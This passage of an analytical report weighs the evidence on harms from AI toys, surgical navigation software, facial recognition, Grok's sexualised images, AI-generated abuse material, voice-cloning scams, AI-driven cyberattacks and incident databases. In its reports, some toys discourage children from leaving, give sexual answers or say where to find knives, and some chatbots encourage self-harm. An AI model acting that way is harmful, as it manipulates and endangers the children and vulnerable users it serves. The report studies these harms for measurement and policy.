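| FoloToy Kumma | Hosted; GPT-4o by default, later unclear | Sexually explicit in long conversations | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Hosted; advertised as GPT-4o mini | Sexually explicit answers | Sexually explicit answers; said where to find bleach and knives |
| Miko 3 | Unclear | Avoided most topics; sometimes discouraged users from leaving | Protested less when users left; chatbot can be switched off |
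| Curio Grok | Unclear; OpenAI and Perplexity may receive data | Avoided most topics; sometimes discouraged users from leaving | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| GoLabs AI Panda | Unknown | – | Sexually explicit answers; listed ten places to find knives |
| Ropet Kamomo | Unknown | – | Took photos in a mode that was supposed to prevent them |

Kumma's improvement suggests that a motivated company can fix this kind of failure quickly. It is less clear whether the improvement came from the new model, new filters or both. Alilo had also promised a rigorous review, in December 2025, but its bunny failed again eleven months later. Alilo either didn't repeat PIRG's tests or didn't act on the results, though both would have been easy to do.

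Amazon began removing most children's AI chatbot toys from its site around the start of December 2026, more than a year after PIRG's first report. A coalition of over 150 groups and experts had asked it to do so in November. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NBC News had also run its own tests, in which a plush cat described historical atrocities in graphic detail. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys. It also removed Miko's products, despite their better results, so it seems to have acted against the whole category and not only the toys that failed. The removals don't affect toys already in people's homes.

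### TruDi: reports, allegations and one recall

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold it for about three years before adding machine learning in 2021. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The model's size is unknown, but software for this purpose should need far less training compute than a large language model.

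Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that American regulators received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it, a rise from about three reports a year to about 25. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025.

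The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, so the risk per operation could have risen much less than ninefold, or not at all. The reports are unconfirmed, several can describe the same event, and the reporting system isn't designed to determine causes.

Two patients who had strokes after operations in June 2022 and May 2023 have sued, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with any injury.

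A recall provides firmer evidence of a different fault. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) reports that version 2.3.1 of the software displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. According to the record, this could lead to leaking spinal fluid, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull, and the cause was a software design change. In September 2023, Acclarent wrote to customers telling them not to use the affected curettes with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2.

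The recall shows that a software change can make a surgical instrument misleading after hospitals have come to rely on it. It is not evidence for the patients' claims, because the recall record doesn't mention AI and the lawsuits concern operations with balloons. Only 141 units were on the market, yet the FDA still listed the recall as open in June 2026, almost three years later, meaning that the manufacturer had not corrected or removed every unit. The record doesn't show who first noticed the fault or how long it had been there.

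Recalls of other AI devices also tend to come early. Reuters cites a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 182 recalls to 60 authorised devices. Of those recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. One explanation is that the devices are tested too little before sale. Most AI devices can reach the American market without a trial on patients, because their makers can cite an earlier device, often one with no AI. But some early recalls may be a good sign, if software makers find and correct faults sooner than hardware makers.

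### Wrongful arrests and a missed earthquake warning

Police facial recognition can fail without its maker ever hearing about it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two arrests involving facial recognition that were added to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, between May and July 2026. In June 2021, Maryland police allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead when they wrongfully arrested and detained a woman. In August 2024, Florida police reportedly arrested a commercial crab fisherman after an allegedly false match. Neither entry identifies the model. The database added the first case about five years after the arrest and the second about two years after, though Atherton warns that such delays partly reflect when editors get to older cases.

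Some simple arithmetic shows why a face-matching system that works well in one setting can be dangerous in another:

expected false matches = false-match rate × number of photos searched

Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. When a stranger tries to unlock a phone, the software compares their face with one stored face and almost never makes a mistake. If the police use it to search ten million photos, they can expect about ten false matches. And if the culprit's photo isn't in the collection, every match is false. Although the software and its error rate are the same in both settings, good results on phones are weak evidence that it will work well in police searches.

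The police may also treat a match as stronger evidence than it is, and someone under arrest may not know that software picked out their photo. Unless someone tells the supplier that the match was wrong, the supplier can't count the error. This was allegedly part of the problem at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

Atherton also lists a failure of the earthquake warnings on Android phones. During the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey in February 2023, Google's system reportedly underestimated the shaking and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The size of the model is unknown, but the system counts as hosted because phones send signs of shaking to Google's servers, which decide whether to issue a warning. Google can therefore compare its estimates with seismologists' measurements, but a phone's owner can't. If the phone gives no warning, the system may have failed, the owner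 may have turned the feature off or the phone may have lost its connection.

### Drift, and updates that never arrive

A product can get worse without anyone changing its software. Engineers call this drift. The data a model receives becomes less like the data it learned from, which changes its accuracy.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that finds 90 per cent of tumours on images from its old scanners but only 70 per cent on images from a newer type. At first, one scan in ten comes from a new scanner, so the program finds 88 per cent of tumours overall. Two years later, six in ten do, and the figure has fallen to 78 per cent. The software hasn't changed, and nothing alerts the hospital to the decline. To notice it, the hospital has to learn which patients turned out to have tumours and compare that with what the program reported. This requires a log of each result, including the software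 version and scanner used, and someone whose job is to check it.

FDA scientists used to test whether AI devices performed worse over time, according to Reuters. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit responsible left or lost their jobs in 2025. A spokesperson for the health department says the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards, but two former employees say the workload of some reviewers has nearly doubled.

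A supplier can also suddenly change a product by replacing the hosted model behind it. A replacement probably improved Kumma, but a worse model could reach every toy just as fast. Either way, the toy looks the same and keeps its name, so earlier test results can go out of date without the owner noticing.

Devices with their own software have the opposite problem, because a correction may never reach them. The TruDi correction depended on hospitals reading a letter and installing a new version. If a company goes out of business, a toy that depends on its servers will probably stop talking, but a toy with a model inside could keep giving bad advice for as long as its battery works. Small models make the second kind of toy more practical, and it would be better for privacy but much harder to correct.

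Keeping logs conflicts with privacy more generally. AI toys that rely on hosted models send recordings to the manufacturer, probably to the model's provider, and possibly to other companies, PIRG's R.J. Cross told Giella. Parents may reasonably want less data shared, but if nobody keeps the conversations, it is hard to establish what a toy said to a child. Brief records of the model version, the safety settings and any blocked answers would reveal some faults without storing a child's voice, but would miss harmful answers that the filter failed to recognise.

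### Can existing product regulators handle this?

One view is that these failures require better enforcement of ordinary product law, but no special oversight of AI models. A medical regulator knows what a navigation system is for and can judge whether it points to the right place, whatever software it contains. The TruDi recall supports this view. It identified the faulty version, the affected instruments and the number of units, and gave hospitals instructions, without anyone needing to know the model's training compute.

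A March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) made a similar case for toys, urging the Federal Trade Commission to use its full authority against unfair or deceptive claims about them. van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, argues that the risk of an AI system depends on where and how people use it, and recommends separate requirements for sectors such as healthcare and finance. Her main example is a small, fairly simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It drew on attributes such as dual nationality and income, and led to unjust debt collection and the separation of families. The case also shows a limit of product law, since product regulators would not normally inspect a tax agency's internal software.

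Toys are a harder case for this view. American toy regulators are used to lead, choking hazards and missing warning labels. They issued 498 violation notices for toys in the first half of 2025, but the inspections behind them were not designed to catch a toy bear that brings up sex after twenty minutes of conversation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also can't automatically order a recall, and virtually all toy recalls are voluntary, as Murray and colleagues point out. An inappropriate conversation wouldn't usually send a child to an emergency room either, so it wouldn't appear in the injury figures.

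Britain has a similar gap. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reports that at least 28 AI toys were on sale there with no evidence of safety testing. The government began investigating after one of them, a plush bunny marketed for toddlers, gave sexualised answers. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, reports that by late November, 52 members of Parliament wanted such toys taken off sale until they were proven safe.

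In January 2027, California will begin a four-year ban on the sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16. New York will begin a five-year ban in February, covering toys for children aged 12 and under. A pause is defensible given how little anyone knows about the effects of these toys. But a ban alone doesn't produce the missing evidence or a test that a toy could pass when the ban ends.

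Medical regulators have more power but still lack information. At least 16 reports to the FDA claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed rhythm, and that no patient had been harmed. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. The company may well be right, but outsiders can't check its conclusion without the recordings.

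The case for relying on existing regulators is strongest when a failure causes a visible injury and the regulator can demand the records, and weaker when the harm comes from a conversation or a missing alert. Giving these agencies more staff and stronger powers could fix some of this without a new AI regulator, but they would still see products one at a time. If a provider's update weakened the safeguards in fifty toys, the toy regulator would have to connect fifty separate complaints, possibly without knowing that the toys shared a model.

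The provider would be better placed to make that connection if it knew its model was in toys. In 2026, PIRG tested whether providers find this out by signing up for developer access. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

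## How much misuse relies on small and open models?

Offenders who use AI to make images of child sexual abuse favour open-weight models, and attackers have begun to pair such models with automated hacking tools. In scams that use a cloned voice or face, the model is usually unknown. These are all misuse, meaning that someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm, whereas the makers of the toys and surgical instruments did not intend any harm.

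Evidence of what misusers could do is easy to mistake for evidence of misuse. Puri's simulated campaigns showed that fraudsters could afford the computing, not that any had used it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine predictions about how such an attack may occur. Such work is useful for planning, but it can't show how much misuse has happened or which models people used.

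### Sexual images made without consent

The largest counts of misuse concern Grok, a chatbot that xAI hosts and that X users can ask for pictures. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that an update in late December 2025 let people sexualise photos of real women and children on a large scale. The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, using one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify whether they were sexual. People checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

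The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from an 11-day period. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Grok made about 4.6 million images in that time, so the sample implies about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. Because the sample contained only 101 images of children, sampling error alone means the estimate for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a different definition and found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images.

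Grok's own account posted the pictures in these counts, so there is little doubt which model made them. It is less clear how many were made without consent. The Center did not examine the original photos or the prompts, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out, so the 3 million could include pictures of people who had agreed and of people who don't exist. xAI then restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

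Nobody can restrict a downloaded model in this way. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 derivatives of image models on two public sites, each made to reproduce a particular person's appearance. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96 per cent targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of the listings signalled that the purpose was intimate imagery. The derivatives came from Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open-weight image models, and people can make them on a home computer.

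Hawkins identifies the models as firmly as the Grok studies do, but measures availability instead of use. The average derivative had about 430 downloads, and someone who downloaded one may have made thousands of pictures with it or never opened it. Nobody can convert 15 million downloads into a number of images or victims, so nobody can tell whether Grok produced more of this material in nine days than downloaded models did in three years.

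### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation legally permitted to view and assess child sexual abuse material, publishes the most detailed investigation of the AI-generated kind. *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

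The total grew much less than the number of videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025 together, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024. The total therefore rose by about 15 per cent in 2025 while still images fell by about a third, which fits the analysts' impression that offenders were switching to video. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that still images then rose again, with the IWF finding 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. These figures depend partly on where the analysts looked and what the public reported to them, so they are a poor measure of how much offenders produced.

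The IWF's evidence about which models offenders use comes mostly from conversations on the dark web forums its analysts monitor. Users there advise against cloud-based models such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the provider might identify them, and some forums ban people who try to use such models. The IWF concludes that open-source models "remain the tool of choice". It also suggests that open video models released in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos, though it does not record such shifts systematically.

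More direct evidence comes from one forum where, in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, some of which offenders had trained to reproduce identified victims of abuse. These models could exist only because someone had published the weights of the models they were built on.

Forums that ban users of hosted models will contain few of them, so the IWF's observations can't be used to estimate what share of all offenders use open models. The IWF has also found companion websites that generate criminal images alongside sexual chats with simulated children. Visitors use such a site as a hosted service, but its operator may be running an open model on a rented server. Students who use an app to make fake nude pictures of classmates probably don't know or care which model it uses.

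CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports give some idea of the harm, but they don't identify the models used, and some of the fakes may not have involved AI.

### Scams with cloned voices and faces

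The public evidence on scams is much thinner. Booth uses news reports collected by the AI Incident Database and finds that reports of malicious uses of AI, particularly scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, more of the database's incidents have involved deepfake video than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. These are trends in news coverage, which leaves out most victims of fraudulent phone calls.

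More than a third of the incidents since 2023 have no known developer. Atherton, the database editor, told Booth that reports of a scam on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta but don't identify the tool that made the fake. A victim of a phone scam may not have a recording of the voice. Even the police would probably need the scammer's computer or account records to tell whether the voice came from a hosted service or a model on a laptop.

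Some providers can recognise their own output. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, offers a tool that it says can detect whether its technology generated a recording. A positive result would trace the recording to a hosted service, but a negative one would not rule out any other tool. Investigators using such tools would therefore link some scams to hosted models and leave a larger number unexplained.

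### Cyberattacks since September 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers used software frameworks that let an AI model carry out an attack with little human direction. Security professionals originally built these frameworks to test their clients' defences.

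*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the low cost to attackers combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which software uses a hosted model, and these resellers sell access to it without the provider's permission. The NCSC gave no figures for how many attackers used each, so its statement is good evidence that open models play a part in real attacks but doesn't show that they play a larger part than hosted models.

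It is also evidence about open models rather than small ones, because an attacker can rent a server to run an open model too large for a laptop.

The NCSC judged that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools did work faster and search more exhaustively, at little cost. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Basic security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

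Three weeks earlier, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had seen a surge in the number of software flaws that companies were finding and fixing, but no matching rise in attackers exploiting them. This may be compatible with a rise in AI-driven attacks, since those could be replacing attacks that people would have carried out by hand. If so, harm has risen less than the number of AI-driven attacks suggests.

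### The misuse that hosted providers report

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had intercepted a large-scale cyberattack that used Claude Code, its hosted programming assistant. Anthropic runs the service, so there is almost no doubt about which model the attack used. An attacker using a self-hosted model would have left no comparable record with the model's developer.

Providers report child abuse material more often than any other misuse. American companies send these reports to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and also takes reports from the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024. The table groups them by what they show about the misuse of models.

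| Kind of report in 2025 | Number | Evidence that someone misused a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of its training data | 1.1 million | No |
| Abuse material in other training data | Over 12,000 | No |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | Over 7,000 | Sometimes; possession doesn't reveal the model |
| Users uploading a file and adding a text prompt | Over 30,000 | Usually, though these are attempts |
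| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file without a text prompt | Over 145,000 | Usually |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | Over 3,000 | Usually |
| Connection to AI unclear | Over 133,000 | Unknown |

Amazon's reports came from scanning public web images before training on them, not from misuse of its models. The company reported 1,098,047 possible matches, then withdrew 99.6 per cent of them as false alarms after human review, leaving 4,376. Without Amazon's reports, the increase over 2024 was roughly five- or sixfold instead of more than twentyfold.

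Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, blames the reporting form for much of the confusion. Companies ticked the same box whether they had found an old image in training data, blocked a user's request or discovered newly generated material. As a result, the public misread the figures for months.

Companies also fail to recognise a lot of AI material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000. Many reports come from services where people store or share files, and these companies often can't tell how someone made a file. NCMEC's labels show that AI was involved, but not which model.

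### Why known cases overstate the hosted share

Setting these reports beside the IWF's 8,029 items might suggest that most misuse happens on hosted models. But a provider can publish what it catches on its own servers, and nobody is in a position to publish the equivalent for self-hosted models. The share of known cases that involve hosted models depends on how visible each kind of misuse is:

hosted share of known cases = (h × H) / (h × H + s × S)

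Here H and S are the numbers of cases on hosted and self-hosted models, and h and s are the fractions that become known with the model identified. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of each kind, and 20 per cent of hosted cases become known but only 2 per cent of self-hosted ones. The public record would then contain 200 hosted cases and 20 self-hosted ones, so hosted models would account for 91 per cent of known cases but only half of all cases. Even if there were five times as many self-hosted cases as hosted ones, hosted models would still account for two thirds of known cases.

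The fractions in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But known cases are fairly likely to underrepresent self-hosted models, because their misuse usually comes to light only when someone seizes a computer, finds the output or infiltrates a forum. The Internet Watch Foundation partly reduces this bias by searching forums where users of open models gather. Its analysts still can't see models on offline devices or in encrypted exchanges, and it thinks there are many more than it can find.

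Misuse of hosted models can be hard to see too. A provider that doesn't keep some customers' prompts will miss cases of misuse among those customers, and an attacker who buys access from an illegal reseller appears in the logs under someone else's account. Grok became the best-measured case because its pictures appeared in public, where outsiders could count them. If Grok had delivered them privately, the public would have had to rely on xAI for a figure.

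A provider that looks harder for misuse will report more of it, and its product may therefore appear more dangerous than others. Amazon said it was not aware of its own models ever generating child abuse material. How reassuring this is depends on how likely its checks were to find such cases.

### Marginal risk

Even a perfect count of misuse by model would not show how much harm the models had added beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This added harm is called marginal risk, and it is small when the existing tools work about as well. OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss by comparing its dangerous abilities with those of other open-weight models, although it measured ability rather than harm.

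How much misuse relies on small and open models depends on whether the comparison removes a single model or a whole class of them. Removing one of Hawkins' 35,000 derivatives would change little, since someone could make another, but removing every open image model would change much more. A regulator needs the first comparison to decide whether to block one release, and the second to decide whether to monitor small models at all.

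Small open models have clearly added to the harm from child abuse material. Offenders could already edit photographs, but they can now train a model on a survivor's images and produce new abuse scenes indefinitely. The IWF has documented freely downloadable models of a woman now in her twenties. Her abuser's images of her as a child had circulated for years. Mainstream hosted services are a poor substitute for offenders because they prohibit such use and could trace it.

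The IWF has found no evidence for the claim that synthetic material reduces harm by replacing images of real abuse, and many of the models depend on real abuse images. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-made material from 2024 and 2025 alone, often children whose offender already had access to them. These cases show that the images can harm identifiable children, but they don't show how many offenders used an open model.

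Open models have very probably added to the harm from sexual images of adults too. Making a convincing fake of a private individual used to take skill and time, and thousands of derivatives of open models now exist for that purpose. How much harm they have added is harder to judge, because a hosted service may offer the same thing. While Grok would edit photos to undress almost anyone on request, an open model added little for a user who didn't mind making the request in public. Once xAI restricted Grok, that user had more reason to download an open model. Controls on hosted models could therefore increase the marginal risk of open ones, even if the open models themselves don't change.

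Making cyberattacks cheaper can add a great deal of harm even if AI gives attackers no new techniques. The National Cyber Security Centre (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency while leaving their goals mostly the same. In AISI's simulated attacks, one attempt with Anthropic's Opus models cost as much as about 70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded only a tenth as often, an attacker with a fixed budget would still break into about seven times as many networks with it as with Opus. This is a rough upper limit, because attackers run out of easy targets and defenders notice noisy attacks.

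How much of that harm is due to open models depends on the resellers of illegal access to hosted models. If that access is nearly as cheap and easy to get as an open model, removing open models would only send attackers to the resellers. If the police shut down the resellers, open models would matter more. The NCSC's statement doesn't settle this, and it doesn't cover models small enough to run on a laptop. Those models may already help with simpler jobs, such as writing fraudulent emails, but the evidence from the autumn's attacks doesn't show that.

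The marginal risk of small models for cloning voices and faces is unknown. Fraudsters impersonated relatives and company directors long before they could copy a voice, and they can also use commercial hosted services. To measure what self-hosted tools have added, investigators would have to find out which tool made each fake, whether a hosted service would have refused the job, and whether the victim would have paid without hearing a familiar voice.

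## What do incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Several public incident databases are probably the place to start when comparing harm from small systems with harm from frontier models. Most of their entries come from news stories, which often omit which model was involved. American medical-device regulators have a different kind of database, because manufacturers must report certain failures by law, and it has different gaps.

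### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports. It accepts reports of any alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 reports by spring 2026, and anonymous contributors had sent in another 934. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts. Human editors then decide whether a report describes a distinct event and group reports about the same event under one title.

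*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD has automated this work. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor retrieves the events tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition, about 1,000 a day. GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The two models then repeat these steps on the full articles, and each event gets the label that most of its articles received.

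Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor and decides whether any belong together. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about a lawsuit or a verdict is likely to start a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of raw entries rose nearly tenfold, but the individual cases are too few to show a trend.

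According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk, severity and other features. The tracker collects no reports of its own, so if it and the database both show a lot of fraud, they are drawing on the same reports.

The tracker's severity ratings are uncertain because even experts disagree about them. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes a test in which two reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final verdict on severity at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. But four of the eight models did worse than chance at assigning risk levels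 under the EU's AI Act until the researchers clarified the instructions. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. None of the five classification schemes in the test covers the size of the AI model involved in an incident or whether its weights are open.

| Tracker | Source of entries | Who admits or classifies them | Latest total |
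|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors and the editor's own searches | Human editors | Numbering reached 1,618 in July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Automated news search | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026 |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | A language model | 1,600 incidents |

In spring 2026 the OECD monitor listed about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, which then had 1,460. The OECD monitor's count is higher partly because it searches more widely and partly because it counts some events more than once.

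### Do rising totals mean rising harm?

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures that Globaia cites. It added 109 entries between February and April 2026 and 148 in the next three months. These totals partly measure how much work the editors did. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that past years' totals can also change as the database adds older events.

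The OECD's counts have risen too, but OECD researchers found that incidents and hazards made up a stable share of all news events about AI. The press may be reporting more harm simply because it is writing more about AI. Measuring incidents and hazards as a share of AI news helps correct for media attention, but the number of news events is a poor substitute for how often people use AI. The monitor's daily output is also unclear, because the OECD's methodology page gives both about 10 and about 30 new incidents and hazards a day.

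The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share involving fraud has risen. This doesn't mean that AI products fail less often, because the share of incidents caused by failures can fall while their number rises. If failures rose from 40 of 100 incidents to 60 of 300, their share would halve. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all incidents in the tracker, so almost everything else has a smaller share than it used to.

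The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds growing coverage of some and intermittent or declining coverage of others. A theme can lose coverage because the problem has eased or because journalists have become used to it.

### What 148 titles reveal about the models

The titles of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618, show how much a reader can learn about the systems involved. Atherton published the full list. The rule below uses only the title and puts each entry in one group:

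- Model or developer: the title names a model or a family of models, or attaches a company's name to the AI system itself, as in "Waymo Robotaxi".
- Product only: the title names an AI product but neither its model nor its developer. ChatGPT belongs here because it has run on many different models.
- Neither: the title says only something like "AI-generated", "deepfake" or "facial recognition".

A name shared by a model and a product, such as Grok, counts as a model. A company that appears only as a victim, an employer or the site where a fake circulated doesn't count.

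| What the title names | Titles | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or developer | 37 | 25% | GPT-4o, Grok, Waymo |
| Product only | 16 | 11% | ChatGPT, TruDi |
| Neither | 95 | 64% | "Purported deepfake", "AI-generated voice" |

A few titles are borderline. One about "Discord's Automated Moderation System" counts as naming a developer, although Discord may have bought the software. One about "Meta's AI-Assisted Layoff Process" counts as naming neither, because the process may have used another company's model. Classifying such titles differently would change the totals by only a few.

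Of the 37 titles in the first group, 26 name a company but no model, and 15 of those involve vehicles or robots. A witness can usually read the maker's name on a robotaxi, but a fake video has no such label. The other 11 titles name a model or model family, but only three identify a version (GPT-4o in two and Claude Mythos Preview in one). Both are hosted models from leading developers. "Gemini" alone could refer to the compact model on a phone or to Google's largest model. No title identifies a downloaded open-weight model.

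The database entries contain more information than their titles. Each entry also lists the alleged developers and deployers, and most readers know that OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Booth's finding that more than a third of incidents since 2023 have no known developer is a better measure of how often that information is missing. Even knowing the developer doesn't establish the model's size, since OpenAI and Google each make both small and large models.

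As a result, the titles don't show how many of the incidents involved small systems. Small systems would account for at least 64 per cent of the batch if all 95 unnamed systems were small, and at most 36 per cent if none were. Reading each article might help identify the model, but usually not when the incident involved a cloned voice on the phone.

### Fifteen entries from Kosovo

Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to look more closely at the local press and then work backwards through older coverage. The resulting entries describe events between August 2025 and May 2026, including fake interviews with voters and a fabricated conflict between two leaders.

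Fourteen of the 15 entries fall under political influence operations, the second-largest category in the batch with 25 entries. Without those 14, it would have 11 and be one of the smaller categories. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country.

The previous batch has a similar cluster. Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe, and nine of the batch's 22 consumer scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. One of them, a video that used the footballer Luka Modrić, dated from 2023.

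These searches improved the database by recovering events that the English-language press had mostly ignored, but they also made countries harder to compare. A country whose press nobody has searched looks safer than Kosovo, and the totals don't show which countries have been searched. Searching for one type of system would distort comparisons between types in the same way. If an editor spent three months looking for failures of models that run on phones, the database would show a surge in such failures even if the models had not become less reliable.

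### How incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions an incident has to meet before it appears in a database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise that AI contributed to it. Someone has to make a record, and the record has to reach a person who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition.

An event must pass all six stages to become a database entry, so the chances of passing each stage multiply. Suppose a shocking answer from a famous chatbot has an 80 per cent chance of passing each stage, and an unfair score from a small credit model has a 30 per cent chance. The chatbot's answer would then have a 26 per cent chance of becoming an entry (0.8⁶) and the credit score a 0.07 per cent chance (0.3⁶). These figures are invented, but they show how moderate differences at each stage could make one event about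 360 times as likely to be recorded as the other. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to overrepresent dramatic harm to well-resourced, English-speaking victims and to underrepresent slow or diffuse harm.

Incidents involving small systems are probably more likely to be missed at several of these stages. A program on a laptop may leave no record, and victims, particularly job applicants, may not know that AI was involved. One entry in the summer batch concerns Eightfold AI, whose hiring tools allegedly scored applicants in secret. Applicants can't complain about a score they don't know about, so such cases usually become public only through a lawsuit, a leak or an investigation. Only five of the 148 entries fall under employment, pricing and profiling, perhaps because such harm is rare or because people rarely find out about it.

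Recent figures are incomplete because many incidents are added long after they happen. Of the 148 entries, 56 describe events from the same three months in which editors added them. Another 35 date from earlier in 2026, 53 from 2025 or before, and four have no date. A count of summer 2026 incidents made in August would therefore be far too low, and it will probably keep growing for years. Comparing it with the count for 2023, which editors have had more time to fill in, would make the recent period look too safe.

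Even a complete count of incidents can't show whether a system has become more dangerous without a measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate exposure for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to estimates of how many Americans used any chatbot.

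| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
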